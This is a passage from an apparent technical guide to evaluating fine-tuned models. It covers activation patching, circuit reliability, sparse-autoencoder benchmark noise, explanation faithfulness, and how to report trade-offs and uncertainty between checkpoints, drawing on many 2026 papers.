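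A necessity test can also find components that a sufficiency test misses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a circuit that must combine the words "Nobel" and "Peace". The necessity test finds all three components involved, but the sufficiency test finds only the last one, where the words are already combined, because restoring either word alone isn't enough.

Evaluators sometimes set an activation to zero instead of replacing it with one from another input. This is convenient when they have no matching pair of inputs, but *reward-lens* (2026) cautions that zeros can put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. The answer might then change because the activation is unusual, even if the component's information didn't matter to the answer.

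To find out whether fine-tuning caused the shortcut, the shop should test the starting model on the same two messages. If that model gives both the same label, the dependence on exclamation marks is new. The shop should also search for the responsible components again in the tuned sorter. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) argues that a map of the important components in the starting model doesn't predict how they will shift during supervised fine-tuning.

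### Reverting an update or keeping only that update

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, applied a similar pair of tests to changes in a model's weights. They fine-tuned the last six blocks of the image half of CLIP, the model that matches images with text. *Reversion* starts from the tuned model and sets selected weights back to their old values. It shows how much the model loses without those updates. *Retention* keeps the selected updates and sets all the other weights back. It shows how much of the improvement those updates can provide alone:

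recovery = (accuracy with only these updates − starting accuracy) / (tuned accuracy − starting accuracy)

They call this second test "retention", but the rest of this section uses "keeping only selected updates" because the test is unrelated to keeping earlier abilities.

The table compares updates to the model's attention, which passes information between parts of an image, with updates to its MLPs, which process each part separately. All figures are accuracies, some calculated from the published recoveries and drops in accuracy.

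| Task | Starting model | Tuned model | Attention reverted | Only attention kept | MLP reverted | Only MLP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in financial charts | 14% | 98% | 98% | 82% | 97% | 98% |
| Land use in satellite images | 47% | 98% | 97% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Aircraft models | 31% | 74% | 68% | 50% | 62% | 61% |

On the charts, keeping only the attention updates raised accuracy from 13.6% to 82.2%, which is 81% of the full improvement. Reverting them made no difference to accuracy, because the MLP updates can also produce most of the improvement. The reversion result alone would therefore suggest that the attention updates were useless. Like component A in the kettle example, each set of updates is sufficient for most of the effect but hardly necessary while the other is present.

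The two sets also largely fixed the same mistakes. Of the charts that the starting model had misclassified, 79% were classified correctly with either set alone. The figure was only 25% for aircraft, where the updates overlapped less and reverting them did more harm.

Accuracy measured only part of what the attention updates contributed. When Liao and colleagues reverted these updates on the charts, accuracy stayed the same because the correct class usually still scored highest, but its average lead over the highest-scoring other class fell from 7.6 to 6.1.

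Keeping only some updates can also exaggerate their importance if the result isn't compared with a random selection of the same size. On the charts, keeping only the attention updates recovered 75% of the improvement in prediction error, but keeping the same number of randomly selected weight changes in each layer recovered about 55%. The attention updates still beat all ten random selections on every task.

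Liao and colleagues used a method that matches weight changes to text descriptions, and found financial concepts in the updates to 41 of 96 attention heads. When they repeated the training on the same charts with generic labels instead of financial ones, the model still learned to fit the labels, but the method found no financial concepts in any head. A model can therefore learn a task without its weights changing in ways that this method can describe.

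These findings all come from CLIP models tuned with one recipe, but the general lesson is still sound for evaluators who want to remove a behaviour. Even if reverting an update has no visible effect, the update may be able to produce most of the behaviour by itself.

### Training a model to be easier to analyse

Redundancy makes circuits large and hard to check. Testing every subset of a circuit with 13 connections takes 8,192 runs, but a circuit with 400 would need 2⁴⁰⁰. Researchers usually respond by improving how they search the model. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) instead trains the model to carry out a chosen behaviour through fewer connections.

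One of the four behaviours is picking the right name to end a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". The method repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how much each remaining connection contributes to the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest 30%. A cut connection passes on the activation from a similar sentence with a different answer, much as in patching.
3. Train a LoRA addition so that the reduced model reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
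4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the behaviour stays within five percentage points of the full model's and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller one.

Training on the original model's probabilities instead of the correct answers makes the model being trained less likely to learn a new way to solve the task.

Senthil Kumar tested the four behaviours on eight models with up to four billion parameters. In 30 of 32 cases, the condensed circuits were smaller than those the strongest existing method found in the unmodified models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without training gave circuits 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights.

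Ordinary SFT also made the behaviours somewhat easier to analyse. The circuits were then about half the size of those in the unmodified models, though still 4.7 times larger than the condensed ones. But SFT raised perplexity on other text by 37%.

The condensed circuits are responsible for the behaviour. For the names task, cutting out the circuit lowered accuracy from 99% to 52%, about what guessing between two names would give. Cutting the same number of random connections left accuracy at 98%. Nineteen of the circuits were small enough to test every subset, and in eleven of these every connection was necessary.

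It is less certain how well a condensed circuit describes the original model. The two gave the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples, but for the names task in GPT-2, the condensed circuit contained only 17 of the 26 attention heads in a published account of how the original model works. Three of the missing heads were among eight backups that mainly take over when the primary ones fail. Someone who used the condensed circuit to decide which heads to remove from the original could therefore leave some backups in place.

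A team could avoid this problem by deploying the condensed model itself, but it would first need to measure the new checkpoint's consistency, retention and safety behaviour again. Condensation is another round of fine-tuning, and its acceptance rule checks only one behaviour and perplexity. Perplexity rose by a median of 9% on text not used in that rule.

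## When is an interpretability result reliable enough to report?

Suppose the shop finds 40 components in its tuned sorter that seem to turn exclamation marks into "complaint" labels. The finding might be an accident of the search method or of the messages the shop used. Five checks would catch most such mistakes.

| Check | How the shop would run it | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
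| Stability | Repeat the search with other seeds and other samples of messages | The result depends on chance |
| Specificity | Remove the components and test the other labels too | The sorter needs these components for every message |
| Random control | Remove 40 randomly chosen components instead | Removing any 40 would have the same effect |
| Causal test | Change the components' activations and see whether the labels change | The components respond to exclamation marks but don't affect the labels |
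| Prediction | Predict which new messages the sorter will get wrong, then test it on them | The finding describes only the messages that led to it |

### Noise in sparse-autoencoder benchmarks

Researchers use a suite of tests called SAEBench to choose between sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests. It first scored one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores was noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

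| Test | What it measures | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | How well a few features can identify a concept | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | How well a written description of a feature predicts when it is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | How far removing features corrects a deliberately biased classifier | 0.351 | 0.086 |
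| TPP, 50 features removed | How much more the removal harms the intended classifier than others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the TPP test, two SAEs would have to differ by almost the whole average score before anyone could trust the difference.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. For sparse probing, the family of tests that includes sae-probes, the rank correlation between scores and the SAEs' true quality was 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the version. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at its usual setting. SCR's fell from 0.65 to −0.64 as the number of removed features rose from 10 to 500. Even with 10 removed, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR. Chanin recommends abandoning both TPP and SCR.

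Small differences between SAEs are hard to detect even with the better tests. When Chanin trained four similar designs with three seeds each, a different design scored best with each seed on nine of the 34 measures. The audit compared SAEs rather than fine-tuned models, but a team that uses an SAE to compare a starting model with a tuned one faces the same kind of noise. If possible, the team should repeat the analysis with a second SAE, because Chanin cites a finding that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

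### Stable circuits that are not specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested circuits for six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units that mattered most to the answer. The task's circuit contained the units selected for at least half of the examples. They then measured two properties:

- **Reuse** is the average share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit.
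- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is removed.

They did this with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and with individual neurons, using two methods for finding circuits, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Unit and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
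| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were stable, and for most tasks, removing the task's circuit did more damage than removing an equal number of random components of the same types. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The shop's 40 components could therefore pass the stability check, the causal test and the random control, and still be ones the sorter needs for every label. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which plausibly do general processing.

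The neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their tasks but covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. This is still far more than chance, because selecting a random 10% of neurons for each example would almost never pick the same neuron in half of 1,000 examples. Li and Subramani also tested SAE features in one model and got results much like those for neurons.

The choice of method also affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. At the component level, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. An evaluator who reports a circuit should therefore name the method and, if possible, confirm the result with another one.

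### A guarantee of stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a way to guarantee one kind of stability. Their procedure works with any existing method for finding circuits:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the dataset, deleting each example from each copy with probability p.
2. Search for a circuit with each copy.
3. Keep a component if more than a share τ of the searches include it, after allowing for sampling error. Reject it if more than τ exclude it. Otherwise, leave it undecided and out of the circuit.

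With 99.9% confidence, each decision to keep or reject a component would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The main image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covered a change to a single example. Covering 59 changes with the same τ would require deleting 99% of the examples from each copy, which is practical only with a large dataset.

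Leaving out undecided components made the circuits smaller. In GPT-2 Small, the only language model in the study, certified circuits for three tasks matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections. On ImageNet photographs, the best accuracy rose from 83% to 95%. This gain is harder to interpret because Anani and colleagues scored each image circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that predicted that class for every picture would score 100%.

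The guarantee doesn't cover specificity either. A component that the model needs for every task would probably appear in nearly every search, so the procedure would probably certify it.

### What a random control can change

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduce CircuitKIT, a software library for finding, testing and using circuits. In one experiment, they tested whether tuning only a circuit's parameters would improve performance on the target task without harming the rest of the model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, updating either the 30% of parameters that a circuit method ranked highest, a random 30%, or all of them. They measured accuracy on 300 other questions and perplexity on general text. Before tuning, accuracy was 41.3% and perplexity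 was 11.05.

| Circuit method | Accuracy: circuit, random, all | Perplexity: circuit, random, all |
|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7%, 66.7%, 67.7% | 12.1, 11.7, 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0%, 66.3%, 66.3% | 12.0, 13.9, 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3%, 65.7%, 68.3% | 14.1, 13.8, 22.0 |

Perplexity was about the same with circuit selection (12.0 to 14.1) as with randomly selected parameters (11.7 to 13.9). Without the random runs, circuit selection would look like a success, because it was about as accurate as full tuning and kept perplexity lower (full tuning reached 14.2 to 22.0).

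Circuit tuning differs from full tuning in both how many parameters it changes and which ones. The random control changes the same number as circuit tuning, so comparing the two tests only the choice of parameters. Freezing 70% of the model protected its general language ability, and the choice of parameters made no clear difference. The circuits had no overall advantage in accuracy either. Their largest lead was three points, or nine questions, and the average difference across 16 combinations of selection method and model was −0.1 points.

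Seth and colleagues call this a null result on both measures, but the table covers only one model, one task and one seed, which is too little to rule out a modest benefit. Such experiments can also be noisy. The full-tuning runs involved no selection and used the same data and settings, yet their perplexities ranged from 14.2 to 22.0.

In the same paper, Seth and colleagues tested whether faithful circuits show which components a model can do without. A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the model's behaviour when researchers patch everything outside it. They ranked components with each of ten methods and removed the lowest-ranked 30%. On the one model and task they report, methods that found more faithful circuits tended to leave the pruned model less accurate (rank correlation −0.78).

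Two causal tests can also disagree about the same circuit. Seth and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that seemed responsible for refusing harmful requests. When they patched the rest of the model, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When they set the rest to zero, the model leaned towards complying. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could confidently report its result and miss the disagreement.

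### An edit can survive while its effect disappears

Some teams edit a model's weights directly to change its behaviour. They might then be tempted to check that the edit is still there after later training and assume that the behaviour is too. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found that this assumption can fail. They made five models answer more briefly by strengthening a direction in their activations that is linked to short answers:

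new weights = W + a × d dᵀW

Here W is a table of weights, d is the direction and a is the strength of the edit. They then fine-tuned all the weights on a general collection of instructions.

After fine-tuning, the three Llama models' answers were at least as short as the edit had made them. In SOLAR-10.7B, the edit had shortened the average answer from 126.5 to 72.1 tokens, but fine-tuning brought it back to 128.2. The edit was still almost intact, since fine-tuning undid at most 0.1% of the change along the direction in any of the five models.

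A second edit, which reduced refusals, gives stronger evidence. The same supervised training removed 69% of this edit's effect on average, but undid only about 1% of the weight change. The training hardly affected refusals in unedited models, so it was specifically counteracting the edit's effect. Glass and colleagues report no such control for answer length after supervised training, so SOLAR's longer answers might partly be a general effect of the data.

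Glass and colleagues suggest that the models found a way around the edit, but they did not trace how. Their explanation is plausible because Liao and colleagues found that separate sets of weight changes can each produce most of the same behaviour. Whatever the mechanism, an intact edit is poor evidence of how a model behaves, so the team should repeat the behavioural test after each round of training.

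### Explanations that stay the same

A language model can also explain its own answers, often by writing out its reasoning first, in a chain of thought. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose the shop's sorter labels a message a complaint and explains that the customer sounds disappointed. The shop rewords the message ten times and gets the same label and explanation every time. If every version ends with an exclamation mark, the sorter could still be relying on the mark, because the rewording never removed it.

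A more demanding test edits the question or the reasoning so that the answer should change, but it works only if the edit is strong enough. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) gives an example in which the model reasons that sandals are designed for warm weather, that snow is cold and slippery, and that sandals in snow make feet cold and wet. The edit changes only the second step, to say that snow is warm and sticky. The other two steps still support the original answer, so a model that keeps that answer may be reasoning sensibly.

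Le and colleagues rate the strength of an edit from 0 to 3. An edit rated 0 leaves the reasoning essentially unaffected, a 1 may interfere with it slightly, a 2 clearly weakens support for the original answer, and a 3 shifts support to another available answer. A judge model's ratings correlated at about 0.89 with those of a human annotator. Embedding distance had almost no correlation with the human ratings, because it can't measure whether a changed word matters to the question.

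Le and colleagues used the judge to rate edited chains of thought from an earlier study, and more than half scored 0 or 1, meaning the edits were weak. A test that counted every unchanged answer as a failure would have wrongly penalised models for ignoring these edits. They therefore propose measuring separately how often the answer changes after strong edits and how often it stays the same after weak ones.

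Results for strong and weak edits should be reported separately, as with directional and invariance tests. Suppose a model changes its answer after 35 of 40 strong edits and 5 of 60 weak ones. The pooled rate of change is only 40%, which looks poor. But the model responded correctly to 88% of the strong edits, by changing its answer, and to 92% of the weak ones, by keeping it.

Le and colleagues also found that editing the question generally affected models more than editing the reasoning, so scores from the two kinds of test aren't comparable. Even a perfect result on both measures would show only that the model's answers fit its explanations. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still reach those answers by a different internal process from the one it describes.

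### A scored criterion or a diagnosis?

Behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. The best argument for scoring interpretability in a profile is that an internal measurement could expose a shortcut those tests miss, such as the exclamation marks, before release. For example, Minder and colleagues' agent could usually identify a narrowly tuned model's training topic from activation differences. June 2026 research on security classifiers also offers evidence that a model's internals can help predict its failures. A score with a threshold fixed in advance would also stop a team from explaining away an inconvenient finding.

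One reason to treat interpretability as a diagnosis rather than a score is that the shop's customers experience only the label. If the sorter handles every relevant kind of message well, a larger circuit or a lower faithfulness score is no reason to reject it. Interpretability scores also depend heavily on the method, and a good score may not predict what happens when someone acts on it, as the pruning experiment showed. A diagnosis can tolerate more uncertainty because it is used to suggest what to test next. If the shop suspects that its sorter relies on exclamation marks, it can add and remove them in 500 held-out messages and measure how often the label changes. That flip rate can go in the profile as a scored result, with the circuit listed as a possible explanation.

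For most teams, diagnosis is a better default than routine scoring, because current tools rarely pass all five checks and a behavioural test can often settle the question an internal finding raises. The exception is a risk that nobody knows how to trigger, such as hidden training content in a sorter bought from another company. Internal evidence may then be the only warning available, and it can reasonably block a release if the method has found similar problems in models where the answer was known. The case for routine scoring would be much stronger if an internal measurement, fixed in advance and repeated across several tuned checkpoints, predicted later failures better than behavioural tests did.

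## How should trade-offs between the criteria be reported?

Suppose the shop has fine-tuned its assistant in four ways and can release only one checkpoint. The starting model labels 62% of messages correctly, gives 88% of messages the same label after they are reworded, and averages 71% on five tests of earlier abilities. The table shows each checkpoint's change from those results, in percentage points.

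| Checkpoint | Target accuracy | Consistency | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30 | −2 | −12 |
| B | +28 | +4 | −1 |
| C | +22 | +6 | 0 |
| D | +27 | +2 | −4 |

A is the most accurate, C does best on consistency and retention, and B comes second on everything. To choose among these three, the shop must decide how much each criterion matters. It can discard D without deciding that.

### Dominated checkpoints

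One checkpoint *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. B dominates D because it is more accurate and more consistent, and it forgets less. If the shop values all three, it has no reason to choose D. No checkpoint dominates A, B or C, so these three form the *Pareto set*.

This step needs little judgement, but the result still depends on the list of criteria. If the shop also measured speed and D were the fastest, B would no longer dominate D. A long list can leave the method ruling out almost no checkpoints. If results on different criteria were unrelated, one checkpoint would dominate another with probability 1/2ᵏ for k criteria, which is 1 in 8 for three criteria and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. The Pareto set also ignores the size of differences, so A would stay in it even if its lead in accuracy were a hundredth of a point.

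### What a weight commits the shop to

A weighted sum can choose between the remaining checkpoints. Suppose the shop cares equally about consistency and retention, and values one point of either as much as w points of accuracy:

score = accuracy change + w × (consistency change + retention change)

The scores are 30 − 14w for A, 28 + 3w for B and 22 + 6w for C. A scores highest when w is below 2/17 (about 0.12), B when w is between 2/17 and 2, and C when w is above 2. The joint score described earlier sets the weight on retention to 1.

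Reporting these ranges is more useful than reporting the winner at one weight. The shop's staff may never agree on an exact value for w, but they can choose B if they all think it lies between 0.12 and 2.

A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose a fifth checkpoint changed the three results by +25, +4.5 and −0.5. No other checkpoint dominates it, but whatever the weights, at least one of B and C will score at least as well. This is because the average of B and C is +25, +5 and −0.5, which is at least as good on every criterion.

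Researchers often set weights by hand. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, studied how much a LoRA-tuned model's summary changes when someone alters the article slightly. They combine three measurements into one risk score, where lower is better:

risk = 0.8 × change in meaning + 0.1 × relative drop in quality + 0.1 × share of words edited

Here quality means word overlap with a reference summary. These are the results for their method, S²R², and an older one, SMART, on a set of news articles:

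| Method | Change in meaning | Drop in quality | Words edited | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²R² | 0.2141 | 0.0185 | 0.4883 | 0.2219 |
| SMART | 0.2220 | 0.0125 | 0.4349 | 0.2223 |

S²R² wins by 0.0004, although it does worse on two of the three measurements. If the weight on meaning fell below about 0.79, with the rest split equally, SMART would win. Li and colleagues call the score heuristic and say they emphasise meaning because S²R² is designed to preserve it. That is a reasonable goal, but weights based on what a method is designed to do tend to favour that method.

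Li and colleagues also published the separate measurements, so readers can check the composite risk. For a Mistral model, they list a risk of 0.4419 for both methods, but calculating it from the measurements gives about 0.495 for S²R².

Equal weighting is also a choice that can affect which model ranks first. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) randomly varied the weights of the six benchmarks averaged by the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the leading model changed in 38% of trials. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 models on the mathematics benchmark. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically (correlation 0.96), so the average counted much the same ability twice. The shop would also double-count if it listed label changes after rewording and after typing errors as separate criteria when the two always rose and fell together.

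### Minimum requirements

The shop could instead set limits, extending the idea of a forgetting budget to several criteria. Suppose it accepts no loss of consistency and at most two points of forgetting. A fails both limits, and D fails the limit on forgetting. B and C meet both, and the shop chooses B, the more accurate of the two.

The limit can also be a minimum accuracy. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) suggests either setting a maximum cost and ranking the systems within it by accuracy, or setting a minimum accuracy and ranking the systems that reach it by cost. If the shop required a gain of at least 25 points and then picked the qualifying checkpoint that forgot least, it would again choose B.

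Limits work well when a gain elsewhere can't make up for a failure, for example when a sorter stops passing threats on to a human. They are less suitable for gradual losses, because a tiny difference in loss can decide whether a checkpoint is rejected or not penalized at all. With a forgetting limit of half a point, the shop would have to choose C, giving up six points of accuracy to save one point of retention. It should therefore report how close each checkpoint came to the limits, which it should set before seeing the results.

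### Ranks that depend on the other checkpoints

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), from Stanford's HELM project, contains one of the best-known full tables of results. It covers 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, calibration, robustness and efficiency, and reports results for 98 of the 112 combinations. HELM originally ranked models by *mean win rate*, the share of other models that a model beats in a scenario, averaged across scenarios. This gives the same order as averaging the models' ranks.

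Average rank would give the shop a strange result:

| Checkpoints compared | Average rank of A | Average rank of B | Average rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| A, B, C and D | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A, B, C, D and a slightly worse copy of D | 3.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

C leads at first, ties with B when D is added, and falls behind B when D's copy is added, even though B and C themselves haven't changed. D and its copy are more accurate than C but worse than B on every criterion, so each pushes C down one place on accuracy without changing B's ranks.

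Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that the top two models on HELM, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, also swapped places depending on whether the comparison included the weaker Cohere Medium. They expect such effects to be common because developers often release several sizes of the same model. A developer could even deliberately raise a model's rank by submitting slightly worse copies of it.

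HELM's newer leaderboard uses the mean score instead of the win rate. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) explain in *HELM Capabilities* that the win rate depends on which models are compared, and that tiny differences in score can reverse ranks. One of the leaderboard's five tests scores answers from 1 to 10, so they rescale its scores to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. The mean still hides differences between tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first overall with 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, but other models were best on four of the five tests.

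The fixed ends of that scale matter. If the shop rescaled each criterion so that the worst checkpoint got 0 and the best got 1, the other checkpoints could again affect the result. This is what would happen to B and C on accuracy and retention alone:

| Checkpoints compared | B: accuracy, retention, average | C: accuracy, retention, average |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1, 0, 0.50 | 0, 1, 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.75, 0.92, 0.83 | 0, 1, 0.50 |

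Models B and C tie when only those two are compared, but B is well ahead when model A is included. A's retention is so low that including it widens the retention scale from 1 point to 12, so the one-point difference between B and C covers a twelfth of the scale instead of all of it.

*Dynaboard* (2021) describes a leaderboard that converts every measurement into units of performance. It ranks the models by performance, divides each gap between neighbours on another criterion by their gap in performance, and averages these ratios to get an exchange rate. For B, C and D, one point of accuracy would be worth 1.9 points of retention. Adding A would raise this to 3.1, so A's severe forgetting would make every point of forgetting count for less.

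The resulting *Dynascore* is a weighted average. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other criteria share the rest, because equal weights could favour fast but useless models. Users can change the weights. On a sentiment task, a program that always gave the most common label scored 35.9 for performance and 100 for robustness. FastText, a simple classifier, scored 53.3 for performance and 65.8 for robustness. The program that always gave the same label had a Dynascore of 57.9, higher than FastText's 57.4, partly because a model that ignores its input is perfectly robust.

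### Treating criteria as voters

Another approach is to rank systems without averaging their scores. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) does this using *social choice theory*, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. For example, each criterion can be treated as a vote, and one checkpoint beats another if more criteria rank it higher. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that adding or removing other models can't change the result of such a pairwise vote. Voting also works for criteria that give only an order, without meaningful distances.

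In the shop's case, C beats B by two criteria to one, but this count doesn't reflect the size of the differences. C scores two points higher than B on consistency and one point higher on retention, but six points lower on accuracy.

Majority votes can also go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give this example from HELM's formal logic questions:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third |
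|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Comparing models by majority vote across three criteria can produce a circle, as when GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 of 57 subjects, although they searched through many sets of three criteria to find them. They also found that in 44 subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others by average rank.

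*Arrow's theorem* shows that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Suppose a rule must turn any possible set of rankings of three or more models into one consistent ranking. It can't then meet all three of these conditions:

- If every criterion prefers one model to another, the final ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the criteria order those two.
- No single criterion always decides the result.

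The theorem covers rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't apply to a weighted sum on fixed scales, which also uses the size of the differences. Gordienko and colleagues examine another possible exception, that real criteria may not produce every possible set of rankings. Majority voting can't produce a cycle if the models can be placed along a line so that each criterion ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. A, B and C can be placed this way because accuracy falls from A to C while consistency and retention rise. In HELM's data, 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and criteria had this structure in all 57 subjects.

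### What each way of reporting leaves unsaid

| Way of reporting | Result for the shop | Value judgement it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | No choice | Only the listed criteria matter |
| Pareto set | A, B and C remain | Any advantage, however small, justifies keeping a checkpoint |
| Minimum requirements | B | Losses within the limit cost nothing |
| Weighted sum | A, B or C, depending on w | A point on one criterion has a fixed price in points on another |
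| Average rank | B and C tie | Every place is worth the same, whatever the gap |

The full table should always appear, because readers can calculate all the other results from it but can't recover the table from any of them.

The best argument for a single score is that the shop has to make a single choice. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* notes that a weighted score can rank every system, while setting limits cannot. People who read a table without a formula still weigh the criteria in their heads, and fixing the weights in advance keeps them from using different weights for a checkpoint they built themselves.

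A single score may also lose less information than it seems to. Sha and Zhao estimate how many separate things a set of benchmarks measures with the formula 1/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the share of the variation between models that lies along the i-th independent direction. For six scores, the result ranges from 1, if they always move together, to 6, if they are unrelated and vary equally. The result for the Open LLM Leaderboard's six scores was 1.7.

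Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) argue in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* that no ranking can satisfy everyone, because one user may need the most accurate model and another a small, fast one. They recommend publishing each measurement separately so that users can set their own weights or filter out models that miss a requirement. They also suggest asking users what they would pay for an improvement. The shop could similarly ask its staff how many points of accuracy they would give up to avoid one point of forgetting.

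A composite score is also least informative when its criteria conflict, as they do within a Pareto set. If two scores have a correlation of ρ, no composite of them with positive weights can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark in one group of 188 models, so no such composite could correlate above 0.42 with both benchmarks in that group. Across all 4,576 models the correlation was positive, so how informative a composite is depends on which models are being compared.

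The shop can reasonably use a weighted score for its own decision if it fixes the weights beforehand and reports the range of weights over which B wins. A published comparison shouldn't depend on one set of weights, because its readers have other priorities.

### How certain are the differences?

All of these methods treat the results as exact. B beats D by one point of accuracy, which is only 10 messages in a set of 1,000, so B may not dominate D.

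The shop should compare the two checkpoints message by message. Suppose B alone is right on 40 messages, D alone is right on 30, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. With b and d as the two counts and n as the number of messages, the standard error of the difference is:

√(b + d − (b − d)²/n) / n

The standard error of the difference is 0.84 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +2.6 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from different messages would widen the margin from 1.6 to 2.7 points either way. Pairing the results by message is more precise because it removes the effect of messages that are easy or hard for both checkpoints.

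A *bootstrap* gives intervals for scores that have no simple formula. The program draws 1,000 messages at random from the original 1,000, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. Each draw must keep a message together with its reworded versions and both checkpoints' answers.

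These intervals don't cover the choice of tests. When Perlitz and colleagues resampled HELM's scenarios in the same way, the top two models swapped places in about 22% of draws. Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three checks on a model that leads by average score:

1. Is its average lead more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks?
2. Does it win on more than 60% of the tasks?
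3. Would someone have to remove more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the result?

On ten public leaderboards, the leader failed at least one check in more than half of the comparisons between top models. The last check is severe because it removes the tasks that most favour the leader, but it still helps find results that depend on one or two tests. The shop can check retention in a similar way by leaving out one test at a time. If B's changes on the five tests are −4, −1, −1, 0 and +1, the resulting averages range from −1.5 to −0.25, all within the two-point limit.

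For a claim about a training method, the interval should reflect the spread between seeds. Suppose five runs of the recipe behind B gain 28, 26, 29, 27 and 25 points. The mean is 27 and the standard deviation is 1.6. With so few runs, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.78 × 1.6/√5, or 25 to 29 points.

Comparing every pair of checkpoints on every criterion can produce false positives. Four checkpoints make six pairs, which gives 18 comparisons on three criteria. If the checkpoints didn't really differ and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 60%. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It helps to choose a few comparisons in advance, since testing only three would loosen the threshold from 0.3% to 1.7%.

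This correction isn't needed when a checkpoint must pass every requirement. If the shop requires the whole 95% interval to lie on the right side of each limit, a checkpoint that truly breaks a limit has only about a 2.5% chance of passing that test, and the other requirements can only lower its chance of release. But the risk of releasing such a checkpoint rises if the shop tests many and releases any that passes.

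The highest score also tends to be inflated by luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 90%. On 1,000 messages with independent errors, the best would score about 91.8% on average. The shop should therefore set aside 1,000 messages from its training data as a *validation set*, use them to choose a checkpoint, and run only the chosen one on the test set. It needs separate validation and test items for consistency and retention too. Repeated attempts can make even a secret test set less reliable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that developers can keep adjusting their settings until the score improves.

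### Comparing methods as curves

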